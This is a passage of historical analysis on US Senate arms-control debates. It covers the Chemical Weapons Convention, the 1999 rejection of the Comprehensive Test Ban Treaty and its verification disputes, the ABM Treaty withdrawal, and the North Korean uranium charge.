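The most important late convert was Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, who had told Clinton that he was still worried about Articles X and XI. On the day of the vote, Clinton wrote to Lott that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other members used those articles to spread chemical weapons, and Lott voted yes. Doubts that Bob Dole raised in September 1996, when he was running for president against Clinton, had helped to sink the first attempt at ratification. In April 1997 Dole appeared at the White House with the retired general Colin Powell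 to support the convention.

One senator's speech suggests how the conditions may have worked. He had supported START II, a 1993 agreement with Russia, because he thought it could be verified. He doubted that the United States could detect cheating under the convention, but said he would vote for the convention anyway if the resolution kept its strong conditions (Congressional Record).

### Why the charge failed

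Four things might explain why the cheating charge failed to stop these treaties: intrusive inspection, a president whom hawks trusted, conditions that won over sceptics, and a deadline. Some later treaties help to separate the effects of these factors, including the Moscow Treaty on long-range warheads, which George W. Bush signed in 2002.

| Agreement | President seeking approval | Inspection | Main price paid | Deadline | Senate vote |
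|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | None on site | Higher defence spending | None | No vote |
| INF Treaty | Reagan | Extensive | Condition on interpretation | Moscow summit | 93–5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Clinton | Declared sites, others on demand | 28 conditions | 29 April 1997 | 74–26 |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush | None of its own | Very little | None | 95–0 |
| New START | Obama | Extensive | Money for nuclear weapons | Earlier inspections had lapsed | 71–26 |

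Inspection cannot fully explain why these treaties passed. The Moscow Treaty relied on inspections under START I, which were due to end in 2009, and Senator John Kerry called its verification a "gaping hole". He and the other Democrats still voted for it, because they preferred a modest treaty to none. New START had its own inspections, yet about two-thirds of Republican senators voted against it. Inspection probably did matter for the INF Treaty, because it gave the Joint Chiefs and undecided senators a solid reason to call the treaty verifiable.

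The explanation that treaties passed because a trusted president backed them fits the INF Treaty, START I and the Moscow Treaty, but not the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clinton did try to draw on senators' trust in his predecessors, reminding them that Reagan had begun the convention and Bush had signed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful case because the Senate considered the same text twice in eight months. In September 1996 the White House could not find 67 votes, and in April 1997 it found 74. By April there were 28 new conditions, the presidential election was over, and the convention was about to take effect without the United States. The inspection rules and the president had not changed, and Russia had not become more trustworthy. The votes show that senators who cited verification in 1996 could vote yes in 1997 without any improvement in verification. Because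 all three changes came at once, the votes do not show how much each contributed.

### The ratification premium

The political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz developed a mathematical model of why presidents make concessions to get treaties ratified. In the model, the president knows whether the rival will comply, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome has to infer it from what the president does. A hawkish president would not agree to cut weapons if he expected the rival to cheat, so his signature shows that the treaty is safe. A dovish president might want the cuts anyway, so his signature is weaker evidence.

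Suppose the senator starts with a 60% estimate that the rival will comply. If a hawk signs only when the rival will comply, the senator can raise that estimate to 100% after he signs. If a dove signs whenever the rival will comply and also half the time when it will cheat, then in 1,000 cases he would sign 600 safe treaties and 200 unsafe ones, so after he signs the senator should raise the estimate only to 75%.

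A dove can make up the difference by winning over a Senate defence specialist who also knows the facts. The specialist asks for something in return, usually spending on weapons the treaty does not limit. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. The deciding senator knows about the concession, but his endorsement still reassures her because he would have demanded much more to endorse an unsafe treaty.

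They tested the argument by comparing two pairs of treaties, each with one signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat. Nixon won military support for SALT I with new submarines and bombers that, according to Henry Kissinger, the administration was "determined to do anyway". For SALT II, Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3% but agreed to about 4% in December 1979, largely to satisfy Senator Sam Nunn. George W. Bush offered almost nothing to win support for the Moscow Treaty. For New START, Obama promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons, and raised this to about $85 billion after Republican gains in the 2010 elections.

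The cases support the pattern, with some difficulties. Obama aimed his money chiefly at winning over Jon Kyl, whose lead other Republicans followed on the subject, but Kyl still refused to endorse New START, and Obama had to find another Republican, Bob Corker. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's view that the Senate would have approved SALT II in mid or late August 1979, which is more optimistic than the accounts by Oyos and Croker.

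The model also assumes that the president and the specialist know whether the rival will cheat. Reagan's officials had access to all the intelligence and were still wrong about Soviet nuclear tests and probably about yellow rain. So a hawk's signature may show only that he believes a treaty is safe.

The broader record of votes is too small to show whether a president's party affects a treaty's chances. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms agreements with Moscow since 1945, excluding the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. Even if party made no difference, there would be a one in seven chance that both failures were among the Democrats' six. Presidents also avoid submitting treaties they expect to lose, so the list probably understates the difficulty of getting one approved.

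Goldfien looks at the same advantage from the public's side, comparing the end of the Cold War with the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. He finds that in both cases an elected hawk sold the agreement to voters who trusted his toughness. Both cases succeeded, so they cannot show how an elected dove would have done in the same position. He also reviews several studies, including a survey experiment by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, that found more public support for cooperation with a rival when a hawk pursued it.

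That experiment helps to explain Reagan's success, but it tested how the leader's reputation affects support, not how a cheating charge does. Public opinion may also matter less for arms treaties than for peace in general. In a Pew survey shortly before the New START vote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

### Sincerity and pretext

Critics of people like Helms have long suspected that verification is a pretext, and Helms gave them good reason. During the INF debate he also argued that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev lacked the authority to sign it, but the Senate set aside his motion by 91 to 6 (Los Angeles Times' *Helms' Bid to Nullify INF Pact Is Blocked* (1988)). He objected that the treaty left the warheads intact, although American officials had insisted on keeping them. Biden said in 1997 that, as far as he knew, Helms had never voted for an arms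 control agreement on the Senate floor. Helms said he could vote for the Chemical Weapons Convention if the disputed conditions stayed in, but the administration could not have met them.

Treaty supporters used verification tactically too. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recounts that in 1988 Senate Democrats wanted the INF Treaty but did not want to help George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign, so they said the treaty was flawed enough to need their help. Nunn maintained that a double negative in one clause would let the Soviets keep producing a key part of the SS-20, and American negotiators had to return to Geneva to address the objections. The journal treats this as a manoeuvre. But the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the Senate's examination had found flaws the administration had missed, so the objections could have been both tactical and correct.

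A senator's vote alone doesn't show which of the two motives he had. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator who has no such wish. A better test is whether a senator names something achievable that would satisfy him, and then votes yes when he gets it. By that test, Lott and Dole look more sincere than Helms, although Dole had an electoral reason to object in 1996 that was gone by 1997.

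Senators can also disagree in good faith about verification because they disagree about how dangerous the rival is. Biden told the Senate that the issue was how much verification was enough to protect American interests. The answer depends on how much harm a senator thinks undetected cheating could do, so two senators who accept the same intelligence can disagree about whether a treaty is verifiable.

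In *The Politics of Verification*, a book with the same title as Krass's, Nancy Gallagher (1999) similarly concluded that prevailing American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates over a nuclear test ban, from Eisenhower to Clinton, in ways that made stable agreement harder. She thought the appropriate amount and type of verification remained unsettled after the Cold War, and she expected coalitions and compromises over verification to keep affecting which treaties were approved. Gallagher later worked for a government task force on the test ban treaty, so she was not a neutral observer, but her account covers decades of debate rather than a single Senate vote.

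The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that better verification can overcome objections to a treaty. The Senate had not yet approved it in 1988, when the joint experiment in Nevada and Kazakhstan removed most of the doubt about Soviet test yields. The two countries then negotiated a protocol that provided for such on-site measurements, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990 by 98 to 0. The Cold War was ending, which would have helped any treaty with Moscow, but the two governments had also fixed the specific problem that critics complained about.

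## The Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban, 1999

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Senate had not voted down a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier. In 1990 senators had unanimously approved a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. The new treaty cut the limit to zero, so its supporters had to address the concern that Russia or China might secretly set off explosions hundreds of times smaller than the old limit.

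### A ban without a definition

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. It has no end date, though a member may withdraw if it decides its supreme interests are at risk. It takes effect only when 44 named countries with nuclear technology all ratify it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing* counted 26 that had done so by the time of the vote.

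The treaty does not define "explosion". Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who organized much of the opposition, emphasized this when he opened his side's case on 8 October. In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record, he read out an answer that John Holum, the State Department's senior arms control official, had sent senators in June. Holum had written that specifying the ban in technical terms would have been "extremely difficult, and possibly counterproductive".

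A definition matters because weapons scientists do experiments that come very close to what the treaty bans. In a "subcritical" experiment, chemical explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States regards these experiments as legal and was conducting them in Nevada in 1997. A "hydronuclear" test does start a chain reaction, but it can release less energy than four pounds of chemical explosive. The Clinton administration held that the treaty bans even these tests, a standard it called "zero yield". Kyl warned that another government could carry them out and call them legal. He added that many drafts before Clinton took office had permitted some low-yield experiments.

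SALT I had also left "heavy" missiles undefined, but the Americans had a better position on the test ban. Stephen Ledogar, who had negotiated the treaty, testified on 7 October 1999 that Russia and the other declared nuclear powers had committed themselves to zero yield, though the treaty's text did not state this.

### Listening for a kiloton

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world: 170 to record seismic waves, 80 to sample the air for radioactive material, 60 to listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere and 11 to listen for sound in the oceans. Many of them did not yet exist in 1999. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares it with member governments. Each government decides for itself whether an event looks like a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection, but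 at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council have to approve it.

The network's designers aimed to detect a one-kiloton explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, provided nobody tried to hide it. An explosion in a large underground cavity registers as smaller than it is because the empty space cushions the surrounding rock. Kyl said this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 70, so a one-kiloton test would look like one of about 14 tons.

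If the seismic formula for eastern Kazakhstan holds at low yields, a one-kiloton explosion in that rock has a magnitude of about 4.5, a 100-ton explosion about 3.7 and a 14-ton explosion about 3.1. Earthquakes become roughly ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Analysts looking for explosions as small as 14 tons therefore have to sort through about 25 times as many earthquakes as they would if they looked only for those of one kiloton or more. They may record a small explosion easily and still find it hard to identify the cause of the signal.

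### The earthquake under the Kara Sea

A false alarm in 1997 had already tested this system. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a front-page Washington Post article, reconstructed how it happened.

That summer the CIA was watching Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in 1990. The head of Russia's atomic energy ministry had recently visited the site. Satellite photographs showed crews lowering test equipment into the ground and running cables from the holes to nearby buildings. One analyst thought the activity on 14 and 16 August was a "dead ringer" for preparations before past Soviet tests. The US Air Force sent a plane downwind on 14 August to look for radioactivity, but it found none.

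On 16 August seismic stations in Russia and Scandinavia recorded a small event. Within about an hour, computers at a prototype of the treaty's data centre in Arlington, Virginia, had placed it at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya, and ruled out the test site. CIA analysts met on 18 August and discarded the Russian and Swedish signals because they thought the sensors were badly calibrated. They concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site.

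The alert they sent to senior officials left out this uncertainty. It placed the event firmly at the test site and, through an error nobody could explain, gave the coordinates of an old Soviet test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador and complained. On 27 August the administration released a statement about a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the test range. Russia's Atomic Energy Ministry called it a tremor under the Kara Sea, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested the accusations were linked to the American debate over ratification, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*.

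Norwegian scientists had told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore. British scientists reported in September that it resembled an earthquake in the same sea 11 years earlier. The CIA's committee accepted in early September that the event had happened at sea and had nothing to do with the activity on the island. Even so, a White House official said in October that the event was more likely than not an explosion. On 4 November, after an outside panel reviewed the evidence, the CIA announced that the event had not been a nuclear test.

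The two sides of the test ban debate drew opposite lessons from this. The CIA's statement emphasized how hard it is to identify very small events. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* pointed out that an unfinished network had correctly located an event equivalent to about 100 tons of TNT, a tenth of the yield it was supposed to handle, and had also detected an aftershock of about 10 tons. The association was right about the instruments. The mistake came from officials who had watched the preparations on Novaya Zemlya and expected a test. But a senator could reasonably worry that the same officials, who had taken 11 weeks to drop a wrong accusation, would be judging Russian compliance under the treaty.

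False alarms would be a permanent problem at this size. The association estimated that about 50 natural events larger than the Kara Sea one occur each day, or some 18,000 a year. If Russia tested secretly once a year and analysts always caught it, but they also wrongly found one in every 1,000 natural events suspicious, 18 of their 19 alarms a year would be false. Satellite photographs and air samples would help them identify the real test, although the photographs misled them in August 1997.

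### What the CIA said in 1999

On 3 October 1999, nine days before the scheduled Senate vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the treaty. The Post attributed this to senior officials, and the CIA did not publish the assessment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the story, two events at Novaya Zemlya in September might have been Russian nuclear explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* added that seismic sensors and other equipment could not settle what these events were. Russian officials said they had used conventional explosives, which legal subcritical experiments also use.

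The report was therefore about the limits of American knowledge. It showed that cheating at very low yields was possible. It was not evidence that Russia had cheated, although opponents of the treaty often treated it as such. Clinton accepted that very low-yield tests were hard to detect, but argued that the treaty would help by giving the United States more monitoring stations and the right to request inspections.

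On 6 October, John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told the Senate about a closed hearing his committee had held the day before with experts from the CIA and the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Record (1999), he said that much of their information about the Russian stockpile, the American stockpile and the ability to verify the treaty was new, dating from the previous 18 months. The intelligence agencies had last issued an estimate on monitoring the treaty in 1997 and had decided on their own that they needed a new one. Warner expected it late in 1999 or early in 2000, so the senators voted before it was ready.

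Secretary of Defense William Cohen, who supported the treaty, also confirmed to Warner's committee that the United States would not be able to detect low-yield tests. Warner concluded that senators should vote no if they had a "reasonable doubt" about whether the treaty served the national interest. But Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican who favoured the treaty and had attended a separate five-hour secret briefing, said on the floor that Warner had privately agreed the evidence could support a vote either way. Warner was present, and the Congressional Record shows no objection from him at that point.

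### The case that others would test in secret

Kyl told the Senate that the treaty was "totally unverifiable". He argued that a government could hide a test underground or conduct an untraceable one at sea. He thought it "quite possible" that Russia and China had kept testing since the United States stopped in 1992, and cited press reports that American intelligence suspected a Chinese test in June 1999 and a more recent Russian one. He offered no evidence that would settle these suspicions. American officials were still making similar charges about Novaya Zemlya in 2019, as the Arms Control Association recounts.

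When Joseph Biden listed five arms treaties that the Senate had approved during or just after the Cold War, from SALT I to START I, Bob Smith, a conservative from New Hampshire, replied that the Soviets had "violated every one of them" (Congressional Record). The Soviets did violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but their clearest breach of the SALT I limits on offensive missiles was a missed deadline. Biden answered that the treaties "seem to work".

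The administration's witnesses conceded that some small tests could go undetected, but argued that these would not be militarily significant. Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, explained why a few months later in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Modern thermonuclear weapons have two stages, and a test with a yield below a few hundred tons does not show whether such a weapon works properly. JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the government, had concluded in 1995 that the very smallest hydronuclear tests would teach a country little about designing a new weapon. Kimball thought the treaty would deter cheating as long as the risk of getting caught outweighed the potential gain.

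This argument applied Harold Brown's 1979 "double bind" to nuclear tests. Kyl rejected it by defining a militarily significant test more broadly, as one that gave a country any information that helped it maintain its weapons or develop better ones. Almost any successful test meets that definition, so no monitoring system could be good enough. His own figures fit the administration's case better than he suggested. He said that American tests of between one and ten kilotons had generally been large enough to prove a new design, and the network was meant to detect most of that range unless the tester hid the explosion.

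John Vessey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Reagan, gave the treaty's opponents a better argument. In a letter that Warner had printed in the Record, he wrote that the United States could keep its weapons modern with very few tests, probably with "relatively low" yields. Vessey did not present this as an argument about cheating, but if it was true for the United States, low-yield tests might also be useful to Russia, which had similar experience. Supporters of the treaty had to maintain that neither country needed such tests.

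The worry about secret tests applied mainly to Russia and China. Kyl argued that Iran, Iraq or North Korea could build a crude bomb without testing, as the United States had done with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. Such countries would have little reason to cheat on a test ban, so by his argument better monitoring would not have made the treaty much more useful against them.

### Ageing warheads

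Kyl spent the first half of his case against the treaty on the fear that the United States, by keeping its word, would lose confidence in its own weapons, rather than on cheating by rivals. He was following six former secretaries of defence, led by James Schlesinger, who had written to the Senate's leaders that week. Their letter asked senators to focus on "one dominant, inescapable result" of the treaty, a decline in the reliability of the American stockpile. One of the six, Melvin Laird, had written in *Reader's Digest* in 1977 that the Soviets were cheating.

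The treaty's opponents argued that the United States could not maintain confidence in its ageing warheads without tests. Designers had expected a warhead, which has thousands of parts, some of them radioactive, to last about 20 years. The United States had previously replaced old designs with new ones before age became a problem. Under the treaty it would have to rebuild old warheads with new materials without testing the results. About a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems that appeared after deployment. The Energy Department hoped to replace tests with experiments and computer simulations, but the programme would not be complete for about ten years. Schlesinger told Warner's committee that the programme could at most slow the decline in confidence.

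Kimball replied that tests were a poor way of finding faults caused by age. A 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories had counted about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1% of them, and technicians found the others by taking warheads apart and inspecting them. Kyl's side was also counting tests that confirmed a repair, so the two sets of figures do not conflict. The laboratory directors first told senators that nothing could be guaranteed without testing. The next day they wrote that they were confident of maintaining the weapons, provided that Congress kept paying for the programme.

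Evidence that was not available in 1999 has since mostly favoured the treaty's supporters. Kyl had cited an estimate that the plutonium cores of some warheads would last 35 years, when many were already about 30 years old. In 2006 JASON reviewed new laboratory studies and concluded that most types would last at least a century. The United States has not held a nuclear explosive test since 1992, and its officials have continued to certify the stockpile.

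This objection did not depend on anyone cheating, because the warheads would have aged even if every other country had obeyed the treaty. Smith connected it to cheating by arguing that if the United States stopped testing while its rivals continued in secret, it would gradually lose its lead.

### Distrust of treaties

Some of Kyl's arguments would have applied to almost any arms treaty. He mentioned the Catholic Church's attempt to ban the crossbow in 1139 and the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact, which renounced war. He noted that Iraq and North Korea had pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build them, and argued that a test ban would only add a promise not to test them.

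Spring's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* (Heritage Foundation, 1999) noted that the UN Security Council would have the final say on punishing a violator, and that Russia and China could veto any action. Clinton had promised to withdraw from the treaty if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. Spring doubted that any president would, because the United States had stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty even after the Soviets admitted breaking it at Krasnoyarsk. This was a fair reading of the record in 1999, but the United States left the ABM Treaty less than three years later.

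### Twelve days

The Senate had ignored the treaty for two years. Jesse Helms refused to hold hearings in the Foreign Relations Committee until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms to act. On 8 September one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor.

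Meanwhile Kyl and Schlesinger had been quietly lobbying undecided Republicans. Kyl later said that by 14 September he had 34 senators committed to voting no, enough to block the treaty, but the Democrats did not know this. At the end of the month Trent Lott, the Republican leader, suddenly offered them an almost immediate vote. They turned down his first proposal but on 1 October accepted his second, for a vote as early as 12 October after no more than 18 hours of debate, because they expected that the treaty would otherwise have to wait until 2001 or later. Biden suggested that an open defeat, with the public knowing who was responsible, might be better than letting the treaty die quietly.

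The Congressional Record shows that on the day of the vote Lott defended the schedule by saying that the Senate usually debated treaties for a day or two. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, disputed this, citing earlier treaties such as the INF Treaty, which had 23 days of committee hearings and nine days of floor debate. The test ban had three days of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. Smith had argued the day before that his subcommittee had held hearings on these issues for five years, and that it was the Democrats who had demanded a vote.

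The lack of time for bargaining probably hurt the treaty more than the short debate did. Some doubtful Republicans had come to support the Chemical Weapons Convention after long bargaining over its conditions. The Senate's agreement on debating the test ban let each party's leaders propose only one amendment. The Democrats used theirs for six safeguards that Clinton had announced in 1995, including his promise to withdraw from the treaty if the stockpile required it. Nobody had negotiated these safeguards with the undecided senators.

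When the Democrats realized they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote. On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. But the Senate had agreed unanimously to hold the vote, so a single senator could block a delay. Clinton asked in writing for a delay but would not promise to leave the treaty alone for the rest of his term. Lott and Daschle came close to a compromise, but Kyl, Helms, Smith and a few others rejected it. Smith said that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

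On 13 October the Senate voted 55 to 45 to return to the treaty, which set up the final vote. All 45 Democrats opposed the motion. The four Republicans who supported the treaty voted with their party for the motion, though they knew the treaty would lose. It fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the senior Democrat, voted "present".

### Merits or politics

Kyl thought the explanation was simple. In *The Real Story*, published in the Los Angeles Times soon afterwards, he said that senators had rejected "a bad treaty" on the facts and that its opponents had never appealed to party loyalty.

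Kimball blamed politics and miscalculation. In his account, the White House had neglected the treaty for two years, the Democrats had demanded a vote without checking how many senators would support the treaty, and many senators knew so little about the subject that misleading claims could sway them. In *The Death of a Treaty*, a 2002 article in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Terry Deibel also said that politics and miscalculation played a large part in the defeat. Kyl had led the campaign against the treaty and Kimball had campaigned for it, so neither was a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times, which had no stake in the matter, described misjudgments by the Democrats, the White House and the Republican leadership.

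The two accounts explain different things. Kyl's could explain why at least 34 senators opposed the treaty, enough to keep it from passing, but not why the Senate voted when most of its members did not want to. At most 45 of the 62 senators who asked for a delay were Democrats, so at least 17 were not. Four Republicans voted for the treaty, so at least 13 of the 51 votes against it came from senators who had just asked for a delay. John McCain was among those who said they would have preferred one. Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican who had often supported arms control, voted no and complained that the Senate had squeezed months of work into a few days.

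The charge of secret testing probably did not decide the outcome. If Kyl's count was right, he had the votes to block the treaty almost three weeks before the Washington Post reported the CIA's doubts, and before Warner's closed hearing. Kyl's newspaper article and opening speech both gave much more space to the reliability of American warheads than to cheating. The former defence secretaries also opposed the treaty mainly because of the stockpile. Some of the senators who decided in October may have found the CIA's doubts persuasive, and Warner listed verification first among his concerns. But he gave two other reasons, and no record shows that he or anyone else would have voted yes if the monitoring had been better.

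### The later reviews

Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to see whether the objections could be met. In January 2001 Shalikashvili recommended ratification, with a joint review by the Senate and the administration every ten years. Kyl said the report "recycles the same flawed arguments" the Senate had already rejected (Spring 2001, *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*).

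In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the full network could detect and identify tests of one kiloton or more with high confidence anywhere, if nobody tried to hide them. In hard rock in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, the threshold was about 100 tons. The panel judged that a country trying to hide a test could not be confident of concealing an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. This left much less room for cheating than a listener might have inferred from Kyl's factor of 70, because the panel also considered how difficult it is to hide a test and what else might give it away. The panel accepted that smaller tests could go undetected, but thought they would harm American security less than a world in which everyone was free to test.

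A second panel of the academies reported in 2012 that monitoring had improved more than the first had expected. In the same four regions, a country that wanted no more than a 10% chance of detection would have to keep its test below one kiloton, even if it muffled the explosion completely. Both panels also concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, if it paid for the work.

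The network's stations detected North Korea's first nuclear explosion in 2006, though its yield was less than one kiloton. In October 2009 Kyl again set out his case against the treaty in the Wall Street Journal. BASIC's *Senator Kyl and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by a British and American think tank, lists his reasons. He argued that the network had failed to collect the radioactive gases that would prove North Korea's explosions were nuclear. This was true of the 2009 test, but after the 2006 test a station in northern Canada had detected radioactive xenon that scientists traced to North Korea. The missing gas in 2009 was a real gap in the evidence, because seismic waves can show that something exploded, but an explosion of that size could in principle be chemical.

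Kyl still had two other objections, that the treaty did not define an explosion and that an inspection needed 30 votes on a council where he thought most members were unfriendly to the United States. The scientists could measure how small a test the stations would detect, but they could not say how 30 governments would vote or whether Russia would agree with the American meaning of "zero". Kyl made these points before the 2012 panel reported. Its findings narrowed the range of tests that a cheater could hide but gave him no reason to drop either objection. He retired from the Senate at the start of 2013 without the treaty coming to another vote.

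## Withdrawals from agreements, 2001 to 2020

The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty after the Soviet Union admitted that its radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty. When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, it was not accusing Russia of any violation.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty had the same kind of withdrawal clause as the INF Treaty, so Washington had to name the "extraordinary events" that justified leaving. Its notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited terrorists and governments that were acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and states that were developing long-range missiles. The State Department concluded that the United States had to build a national missile defence, which the treaty forbade.

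In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) told Americans that the old hostility with Moscow had gone. An accusation of cheating would have undercut that claim. Like Bush, *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to better relations with Russia and new threats from elsewhere. In 2018, the same think tank had published a leading argument for quitting the INF Treaty.

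President Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences, according to PBS (2001). On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered the declaration more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never taken effect and the two presidents had just signed the Moscow Treaty. But Russia could now keep its old multiple-warhead SS-18s in service longer, which made it cheaper to maintain the force that the Moscow Treaty allowed.

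In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a heavy missile with multiple warheads, an undersea drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He said they were largely a response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty. Reif (2018), in *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, noted that American defences were too limited to stop Russia's arsenal, and that Putin was running for re-election. Putin's explanation is hard to reconcile with his calm reaction to the withdrawal announcement in 2001. He may have worried about what American defences would become, or he may have wanted the weapons anyway and used the withdrawal to justify them.

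### North Korea's uranium

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon. In return, the United States and its allies were to supply fuel oil and build two reactors for electricity. Bombs can be made from either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the agreement dealt with uranium only indirectly, through a North Korean pledge to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants.

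In October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly told North Korean officials that the United States had learned of a secret enrichment programme. Boucher (2002) said in the State Department statement *North Korean Nuclear Program* that the officials had acknowledged the programme, but North Korea later denied that they had. In November the CIA reported that the North was building a plant of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. It said the plant could make enough uranium for "two or more nuclear weapons per year" as soon as the middle of the decade (Arms Control Wonk, 2007).

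John Bolton was then the State Department's senior arms control official. In his 2007 memoir, he called the intelligence the "hammer" he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, titled one chapter of *Hinge Points*, his book about North Korea from Stanford University Press, "Disastrous consequences of Bolton's hammer". An account published by the Arms Control Association likewise describes hard-liners who had "seized on" a new intelligence estimate before the October talks.

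PSU Vanguard's *Pyongang can’t be trusted with arms* quoted Bolton as saying at the time that North Korea's breach was so fundamental "that you can't put Humpty Dumpty back together again". He doubted that Congress would ever pay for the agreement again. According to Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, President Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had honoured its side and North Korea had not. His claim was generous to the United States, because the first promised reactor had a target date of 2003 and the builders had poured its first concrete only in August 2002.

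The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November 2002. In late December North Korea lifted the freeze and expelled the international inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Nautilus Institute. It then began extracting plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had kept under seal. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs. North Korea tested a plutonium bomb in 2006.

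Meanwhile, the uranium charge looked weaker. The CIA's later reports grew vaguer, and *Did North Korea Cheat*, an article published during the dispute, asked how much credible evidence supported it. In early 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told senators that the agencies had "high confidence" that the country had been buying what a production-scale programme needed. They had only "mid-confidence" that the programme still existed, according to KPBS (2007). Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said that Washington did not know how far the North Koreans had got, the Arms Control Association reported.

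In the Washington Examiner's *Bolton* (2007), Bolton accused "a lot of people in the State Department and the Washington commentariat" of rewriting history. He had a point, because DeTrani had not withdrawn the finding that North Korea was buying the equipment, and that alone suggested an intention to break the agreement. But DeTrani had lowered the agencies' confidence in the programme itself, and the 2002 claim that a plant was under construction went further still.

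Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, described a modern industrial centrifuge plant that North Korea showed him and two colleagues at Yongbyon on 12 November 2010. His hosts said it would make reactor fuel. He estimated that, if converted, it could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs at the usual planning figure of 25 kilograms each. That was near the scale the CIA had predicted, but about five years later than it had predicted. In a second account that year, Hecker wrote that he was not surprised that the programme existed but was "stunned" by its 2,000 centrifuges. DeTrani (2013), in *Testimony of Amb. Joseph R. DeTrani*, told the Senate that American analysts believed this plant and others that North Korea had not disclosed were for weapons.

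The enrichment plant largely confirmed the charge that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium in secret. It does not show what the North had built by 2002, or whether it would have pressed on as hard if the 1994 Agreed Framework had survived. Even so, the way Washington acted on the charge turned out badly. In 2002 the uranium programme was years from producing a bomb, while the freeze was keeping existing plutonium in the fuel rods. Washington could have confronted North Korea over the uranium and tried to keep the freeze. Bolton would have replied that Congress would not pay a government it knew to be cheating, and Congress probably would have been hard to persuade.

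### Two agreements that cheats might escape

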